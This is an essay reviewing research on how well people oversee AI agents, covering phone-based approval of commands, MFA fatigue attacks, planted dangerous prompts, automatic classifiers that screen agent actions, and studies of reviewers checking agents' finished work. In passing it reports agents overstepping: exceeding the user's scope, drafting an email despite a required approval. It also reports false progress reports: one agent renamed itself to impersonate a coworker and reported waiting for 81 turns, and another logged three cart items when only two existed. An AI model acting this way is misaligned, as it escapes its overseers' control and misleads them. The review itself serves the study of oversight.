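Phones seem to make people less careful about false news. *Slow the scroll* (Tutella, 2024) describes two studies by Liao, Sundar and colleagues. In the first, 116 people looked at emails and misleading pictures, and the main difference was that phone users got through them faster. In the second, 241 students looked at false news items and phishing emails. Phone users were less vigilant about the false news, especially if they used their phones out of habit, but PC users clicked more of the phishing links. Participants used their own devices wherever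 they were, with their usual notifications, so the studies measure the effect of using a phone in daily life more than the effect of its screen.

Sundar suggests that people on phones are less likely to pursue something if they have to switch apps. This would explain both results, because opening a phishing link and looking up a doubtful story both take an extra step. People who don't take that step are protected from phishing but left misinformed by the story.

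When an agent asks for permission, approving the command takes one tap, while checking it takes an extra step. The phishing results are therefore a reason to expect less checking of agents on phones, even though they look reassuring. Since people are reluctant to take extra steps, an agent app could make them safer by putting the approval of dangerous commands a step further away than the details.

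### Approving a login with one tap

The nearest everyday parallel to approving an agent's command with one tap is approving a login on a phone. Many companies ask people to confirm a login this way after they enter a password. In the simplest version, they get a notification and tap to approve or refuse. Someone who has stolen the password can trigger the same notification, and a careless tap by the owner then lets the thief in. The right answer is clear, because nobody should approve a login they didn't start.

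Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of people accepted a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, a thief with a thousand stolen passwords would get into about ten accounts by sending one request to each.

CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that thieves can also send hundreds of requests in a short time, until the owner presses accept by accident or to make them stop. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. People accepted 5% of them, and most of those who did had received between one and five requests.

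The two figures can be reconciled. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, an attack with five requests would succeed 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of the time. Real requests aren't independent, because a second one might wear a person down or make them suspicious. But a low rate of mistakes per prompt can add up to a serious risk, and an overseer may answer far more than five prompts in a day.

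These figures also show that most people don't accept whatever appears on their phones. However, login prompts are easy to judge, because people only have to remember whether they just tried to log in. They can also stop the attack by doing nothing. An overseer, by contrast, did start the agent's work, has good reason to approve most of its requests, and leaves the agent stuck if she ignores them. People would probably approve a bad command among many good ones more than 1% of the time.

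The main remedy for unwanted login approvals is number matching, which requires the person to type a number shown on the login screen into their phone. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), guidance from the Western Australian government, explains that people can't approve a request unless they can see the login screen. Sending more requests doesn't help an attacker either, because each one has a new number. Microsoft has made number matching standard for notifications from its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

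No published figures appear to show how far acceptance fell after the change, so the case for number matching is based mostly on its design. Ping Identity, which sells login software, describes a version in which people choose from three numbers on the phone, and notes that someone tired of the requests may press one just to stop them. That guess would be right a third of the time, compared with about once in a hundred tries if the person had to type a two-digit number.

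Number matching works because it makes people look at a second screen before they approve. If an agent's app copied this exactly, the overseer would read a number in the desktop terminal and enter it on her phone, which would prove that she was at her desk but not that she had read the command. The app could more usefully ask for something she could learn only by checking, such as how many branches the command would delete. This would be too tedious for every prompt, but reasonable for the few irreversible actions.

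### Reviewing code and agents' actions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on reviewing code on phones, either. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) covers 54 papers on how factors such as naming conventions and the choice of programming constructs affect how easily people read code. Most measured whether people answered questions about the code correctly, so a good method for comparing devices already exists. The papers often tested whether people could trace what a program does, but rarely whether they could relate similar pieces of code. A small screen would probably make the second task harder than the first.

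Research on approving agents' actions has so far focused on other questions. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool that lets someone open, edit and confirm an agent's full email draft or plan on a phone, instead of reading through long chat messages. This should avoid the problem of the short hotel list, but the paper shows that such a tool can work, not that people catch as many errors with it as they would at a desk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) examines how developers approve what coding agents do. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, so a command that someone approves on a phone may often not be checked again.

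A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could seat people in a quiet room, randomly assign each person a phone or a monitor, and have them all review the same commands, some of them bad. A second group could do the same task while holding a conversation, to show whether distraction does more harm on a phone.

### Which errors a phone is likely to hide

Until someone runs that test, we have to infer the likely effects from other evidence. On a large monitor, the developer can put her original request, the agent's command and the file it affects side by side. On a phone she usually sees only one at a time, so she has to remember one while reading another.

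Arthur, Keiser and colleagues (2018), in *Unproctored internet-based device-type effects on test scores*, found some support for this step. People's working memory (their ability to keep information in mind while using it) was more closely related to their scores on mental ability tests when they took the tests on phones than on desktop computers. We would expect this if reading on a small screen requires more working memory.

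If the developer forgets the exact wording of her request while on her phone, she has to leave the prompt, scroll back to find it and return. Suppose this takes 20 seconds, while glancing across a monitor at her desk takes five. If one command in 50 goes beyond what she asked for, and each such error takes ten minutes to repair, checking saves an average of 12 seconds of repair time per command. That is more time than a check takes at her desk but less than it takes on her phone, so she could check every command at her desk and none on her phone, even if she cares equally about the result in both places.

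The hotel experiments complicate this account, because students with the short list tried to find what was missing and opened more pages than students with the full list. But they would have had to open all 11 pages to learn what the full list showed at once, and on average they opened far fewer. An overseer on a phone may likewise tap more than she would at her desk and still see less information.

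She is therefore most likely to miss errors that she can find only by comparing two places. She has to compare the command with the request to notice that an agent has exceeded its scope, and "all tests passed" with the test results to catch a false summary. To find two forgotten pages out of forty, she has to check the list of changed files against the list of pages she wanted. Many silent defects also require a comparison. For example, if an agent changes a function to return a price in cents while another file still expects dollars, each file looks fine by itself.

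A short command to erase a production database is as alarming on a phone as on a monitor if the app shows the whole command, and so is a failed test if the notification includes the result. The branch deletion during the developer's meeting is harder to judge because, although the command fits on one line, she has to compare it with her earlier request.

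## Tests of people approving an agent's commands

To test whether a busy overseer would stop a command like the branch deletion, researchers need to show people a command that the researchers know is bad. Anthropic did this in 2026 with people who were busy coding, and others have tested people whose only task was reviewing. None of these tests compared phones with larger screens, so their results concern attention and information rather than display size.

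### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was of their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

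The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier screens commands in place of a person. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
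| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

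Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this decline. But people who tap Allow without reading get through prompts faster, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor decided when to make the swap.

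I think the 17% matters more than the decline. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses.

Divided attention might explain the misses, since the testers were trying to write code. But the study had no group that only reviewed prompts, so it can't show how much the coding mattered. The testers also had little to lose, because the commands could only damage a temporary test environment. A tester who approved a command for that reason would still have been counted as missing it. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made testers more careful, or it might have made them hurry to finish the coding.

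Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, which we would need to calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused 3% of them, d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 0.4%, it would be about 1.6, and their reluctance to object would explain more of the problem.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But an independent experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that people busy with their own task rarely notice trouble. Of 303 people given realistic work to do with an agent that someone had tampered with, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

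### When reviewing is the only task

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to do nothing but approve or deny an agent's requests. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing the instruction and where the file came from.

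Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information. The values of d′ below follow from each group's combined results.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description, as in a conventional prompt | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
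| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

People with no other task still approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. Seeing the agent's history made them better at telling bad requests from good ones and more likely to object, but they took about twice as long. Organising the history around the request's consequence probably made them faster, but its effect on unsafe approvals could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each layout.

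*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases over a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

Approval rates varied across the seven. About 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Some who approved the phone call may have understood that nobody had asked for it and thought it was a good idea. Yan counts this as approving overreach, but it isn't clearly a failure of attention.

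### The approval game

The largest set of decisions comes from a browser game in which players allow or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game freezes for a few seconds when they make a mistake. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the harmful commands, but the rate varied by type of harm.

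| Harmful commands | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | 11.7% |
| Making lasting changes to the computer | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Scope violations | 35.0% |

The site's examples of scope violations are commands that read stored login details, which someone could question without knowing what the user had asked for. The branch deletion looks reasonable until you compare it with the request, so the 35% may understate how often people miss actions of that kind.

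Players did even worse when a harmful command had a familiar name. Three harmful commands in the game looked like routine project tasks, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code. They missed the worst of the three 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed what the command would do.

Hossain's reviewers benefited from seeing the history, but they had no time limit. Players in a hurry apparently didn't read the history or didn't understand it. An overseer in a meeting is probably more like the players, so the prompt itself should contain the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies the same weakness outside games. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files, including 31 in which the prompt was uninformative.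 Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of commands to delete files that the project could easily regenerate, and 59% of commands to download software from an internal source. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. 7% of players approved every command.

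The players chose to take part and knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were harmful, far more than in ordinary work. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end, when players were also running out of time. The game has only 37 harmful commands, so the miss rate for each category depends on fairly few examples. But players faced all four categories under the same pressure, so the differences between categories are more informative than the overall miss rate.

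The four tests differ in more than whether people had something else to do.

| People tested | Other task | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers shown a conventional prompt | None | 50% | 45% |
| People supervising a simulated day | None | 39% | 60% |
| Game players | None, but a time limit | About 34% | About 66% |

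The people with another task stopped by far the fewest bad commands. Divided attention may be the main reason, but they also saw only one bad command in a whole session and hadn't been told to look for any. To separate these explanations, researchers could give two groups the same commands, one in 50 of them bad, and have only one group write code at the same time.

### Why a rejection rate isn't a detection rate

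In daily use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Both rates depend on what the agent proposes, so they are not enough to conclude that users catch problems in plans and miss them in prompts.

Hossain's reviewers rejected about 27% of requests when they saw a conventional prompt. If only 1% of the requests had been unsafe, the same people judging in the same way would have rejected about 9%. The rejection rate can therefore fall by two-thirds without reviewers becoming any less vigilant.

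People also reject plans because they've changed their minds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Until logs record why people reject plans, we can't tell how much of the 39% reflects errors people caught. Measuring how well people detect errors in plans would require planting errors in them, as Anthropic did with prompts.

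Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for prompts earlier in 2026, so the rejection rate has since more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may propose fewer things worth rejecting. Many users have also told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands, which changes the mix of prompts they still see.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports don't settle how carefully people review in practice, and the 143 refusals in Anthropic's study suggest that people who intend to review carefully may not keep doing so during a coding session.

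### The case for letting a model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the harm from prompts goes beyond the bad commands that people approve. Trębacz and colleagues point out that frustrated users switch to modes with no enforced limits, or write rules that let almost anything through. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that runs a Python program to go ahead without a prompt. This spares them many harmless prompts but also removes the prompts for harmful commands.

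Prompts also slow the work down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that auto-mode users at business customers that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap supports automatic screening, but people chose which mode to use and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also exclude harm in sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

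Screening models also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. People had caught some of the 52 mistakes, because some came from sessions in which an employee refused the action. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of broadly similar invented cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate for Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests.

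In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has access to the user's messages, so it doesn't lose track of the request as a busy developer might, but it still has to determine how much the request covers.

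Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. An overseer who reads the agent's reasons before deciding could be swayed by such an excuse.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object to automatic screening for a different reason, which would apply even if the screening were accurate. They examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither see nor control. In their tests, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had selected "Needs approval" for that tool. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool completely. OpenAI's Codex let users turn automatic review off, but only for all tools at once.

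Whether screening is an improvement depends a lot on the person it replaces. Anthropic's earlier post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It would probably be an improvement for the developer in the meeting, unless a command fits what she said but not what she meant, as the branch deletion did.

### Keeping people for the risky decisions

Screening can still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people the uncertain ones, with a note on what evidence is missing.

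This would make bad prompts much more common. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier with the error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests screens 10,000 actions. It would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed everything it blocked, about one prompt in six would be for a dangerous action. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

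People could also spend longer on each decision if they had fewer to make. In OpenAI's illustration, automatic review cut the interruptions from 720 to 3. Hossain's volunteers needed 16 seconds for a conventional prompt, and at that rate 720 decisions would take more than three hours. Three decisions with the full history, at 33 seconds each, would take less than two minutes.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when a reviewer gets tired. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly is

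r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the number a person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each one, and reaches the minimum of 20% at the 65th. In this simulation, asking about all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about the riskiest 64% let through 42%.

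The simulation shows how asking more often can make people less safe, but Turan says this result comes from the fatigue it assumes, not from measurements of people. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were risky, so the 64% doesn't show how often an agent should ask in ordinary work.

Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10 to the participants. Seven of those 10 were overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people who decided on everything. Participants who had the model's help spent about 12 seconds on each decision, while the others spent 8, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for the others. Yan didn't test that difference, and it may be chance, but there is no sign that filtering out routine actions made people stricter. Eighteen prompts may have been too few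 to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has answered hundreds.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could always allow an action, never allow it, or have the assistant ask. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a time when the person may be busy.

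Yan suggests that an agent could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Asking about the rule separately, at a quiet moment, seems safer than adding "always allow" to a prompt that someone is trying to dismiss.

### Designing agents around human attention

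Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers design agents to finish tasks quickly and leave users to supervise however they can. They reject the idea that people's limits are simply a reason to give them less to do, because the more an agent does alone, the less its overseer practises the work and follows what is happening. She is then least prepared when she has to step in.

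They propose making developers and employers responsible for the overseer's attention. An agent could group related actions and present them together, or ask the overseer to record her own view before showing its recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, share long shifts among several people, and stop rewarding staff for how much they approve. Ideally, the person who reviews an agent's work would not benefit from getting it finished, which would rule out the developer in the meeting, because she wants her branches cleaned up.

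They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Anthropic's swapped prompt worked in much the same way. An employer who planted errors regularly would see when an overseer needs a break, and the overseer would occasionally have a bad command to find. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

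Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent needs them to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired person may not read them and a confident explanation can increase misplaced trust. They add that even if well-behaved agents eventually need no supervision, people have to supervise the agents that exist now.

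Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis fits the 17% that testers caught early in a session, since fewer prompts alone wouldn't have helped those testers much. Their remedies are less certain, because they collect ideas from many fields but don't test the combination on people supervising agents. They also note that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. Users might tolerate an extra question before each of three approvals, but with 720 they would probably turn the prompts off, so this approach may need automatic screening to reduce the number of approvals.

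Another option is to limit what the agent can reach, so that less depends on anyone's judgement. Willison accepts that automatic screening is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, confining Claude Code to a restricted area cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic relies more on fixed boundaries for Claude Cowork, whose users often can't read technical commands.

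If the developer's agent could have changed only the copies on her laptop, it could not have deleted her colleagues' branches, whatever she tapped during the meeting. But if she had wanted it to clean up the shared server, someone would have had to give it access, and deciding how much access to give takes the same care as reading the prompt.

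## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

An agent can produce bad work even if every command it runs is harmless. AI models now screen most commands, so the finished work may also be the first thing the overseer looks at. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how well people find errors in finished work. Participants in one study checked small programs one at a time, while those in the other started by running three web tasks at once.

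### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. A written brief listed the requirements for each task. The agent wrote code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before handing in the code, they had to get it past automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

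The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce in each of the six tasks. Its code was correct in two, had a silent defect but passed the checks in two others, and failed the checks in the last two, where a comment explained the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Some defects were much harder to find than others.

| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time |
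|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Build a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
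| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |

The hardest defect was a one-character error. The code checked whether one class started before or exactly when another ended, but it should have checked only for "before". As a result, the code merged a class ending at ten and another starting at ten into one long class.

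People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents often apparently doesn't teach people to check an agent's work.

Participants couldn't finish a task until the checks passed, so they could hardly overlook the visible failures. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a busy person would ignore a failed test.

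### Finding the missing refund

The billing function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version also left out refunds, an error that many tests would not reveal.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

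Someone who ran the first two tests would get the right answer both times. The second test even looks thorough, because it covers a special case from the brief. A reviewer would think of the third only if she noticed that the brief treats refunds and cancellations differently and knew that the total should be zero. She could also find the error by reading the code with that distinction in mind.

Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong. A more specific request, such as one for the total after a charge and an equal refund, would expose the defect. The developer could send that request from her phone during a meeting, but she would first have to think of it.

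### Where the checks went wrong

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to find it. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but 43 of these attempts were unsuccessful. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, which shows where those 43 failed.

| How far the attempt got | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
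| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of these cases, nobody tested any particular requirement. One participant "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests and the required checks passed. Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and found the tag defect.

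The five people who misread the evidence in front of them had already done the difficult part. They still had to compare the wrong total with the right one, and the theories of attention predict that people make such comparisons less accurately when they are busy with something else. A distracted reviewer would probably fail more often at this step as well as the earlier ones, but nobody in this study had a second task.

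After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had actually worked. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they were better at recognising it. They may have learned from the results, become used to the tasks, or started looking for tricks. One participant said the first results made him think "there might be a trap in the questions". Overseers rarely get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

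### Time, pauses and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of that gap is the time they spent correcting and retesting the code after finding the defect. Spending longer also didn't guarantee that they would find it, since they averaged 8.7 minutes on the room-booking task, where nearly everyone missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most people caught it.

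Even so, the pace matters to someone supervising several agents. At 10.8 minutes each, she could check five or six pieces of work like these in an hour, compared with ten at 5.8 minutes each. If ten agents each finish one piece an hour, she can keep up only by working as fast as the people who missed the defects.

When participants fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with about 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading or thinking, but an employer couldn't use pauses in typing to identify careful reviewers, because someone answering messages on another device would appear to be pausing too. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

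Participants' confidence didn't help identify the failures either. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that reviewers should get a second opinion when unsure would have caught at most nine of those defects. Average confidence also hardly fell after participants had seen their first-round mistakes.

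People were somewhat better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves almost one point more thorough for the defect they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

The share of silent defects people catch at work could be higher or lower than the 39% in this study. It could be higher because participants had nothing to lose by getting the functions wrong, and one said he put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. It could be lower because the functions were short, while a real change may run to thousands of lines. The agent also produced faulty code in two-thirds of tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

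### After the agent fails visibly

Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the defects came before or after that round's visible failure, although seeing an agent fail might make people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful, and that a single success undid the change. This explanation would fit the ship-classification experiments, in which an adviser's latest result had a particularly large effect on how reliable people thought the adviser was.

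The evidence is thin, though, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The numbers also don't quite fit the explanation that extra care wore off, since people should then have gone back to fixing about four in ten, not one in eleven. The correct task may have made them more trusting than they were at the start, or the group may have happened to include weaker reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

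### What people do while an agent works

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly used AI. Some described doing other things while an agent worked, which the experiment did not include. One would give an agent a request, do something else, and come back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

Interviewees sometimes chose to check less, either because a task was unimportant or because the AI had done well before. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." These two people would need different remedies, since a reminder might help the second but would give the first no new information.

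Interviewees also pointed out that a person can stay active without evaluating anything. One described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". The log of such a session would contain many human messages, even if the person had checked only whether the result seemed to work.

### Three web tasks at once

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise several agents at once. The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. The overseer can edit the agent's plan, watch the browser, take over the controls and switch between runs. All 12 participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, but not with this one.

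Each person started three tasks at the same time. The results below are for the person and the agent as a team, and exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

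In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two. Comparing the log with the cart would have exposed the false summary.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed. The system had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right time.

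Some participants noticed a problem but accepted the wrong result anyway. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it.

Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, mostly because the agent was slow. Several liked having summaries and screenshots to return to, but most found the full record long and repetitive. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back," which resembles the difficulty of resuming an interrupted task.

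The study had no group that ran one task at a time. Most people might have failed the aquarium question even with their full attention, so we can't tell from the wrong results how much harm the multitasking did.

### Evidence that is already in the record

Reading the agent's record can help, because it often contains evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In most of those cases, no agent acted on it.

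The mistakes typically began about a fifth of the way through a run, and the symptoms appeared much later. An overseer who returns at the end and reads only the last few steps would therefore tend to miss where they began.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer glancing at her phone during those turns would see a plausible status message every time.

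In the other 28% of failed runs, even a careful reader might find nothing in the record that contradicts the mistake. She would have to check something outside the record, as the participant with the pizza order could have done by looking in the cart.

### A clearer display and more confidence in wrong answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried to make the record easier to check. They showed 12 people answers the agent had already produced, with three kinds of summary. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

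People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

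For the final study, the researchers made a new display that combined the specification with the full record and let people jump from each requirement or assumption to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

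| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved about 40 seconds when people spotted an error, although with so few participants this could be chance. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People accepted the same number of wrong answers as before, and were more confident when they did.

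One likely reason is that the display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, so any error in the record also made the check mark wrong. Participants also tended to verify the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

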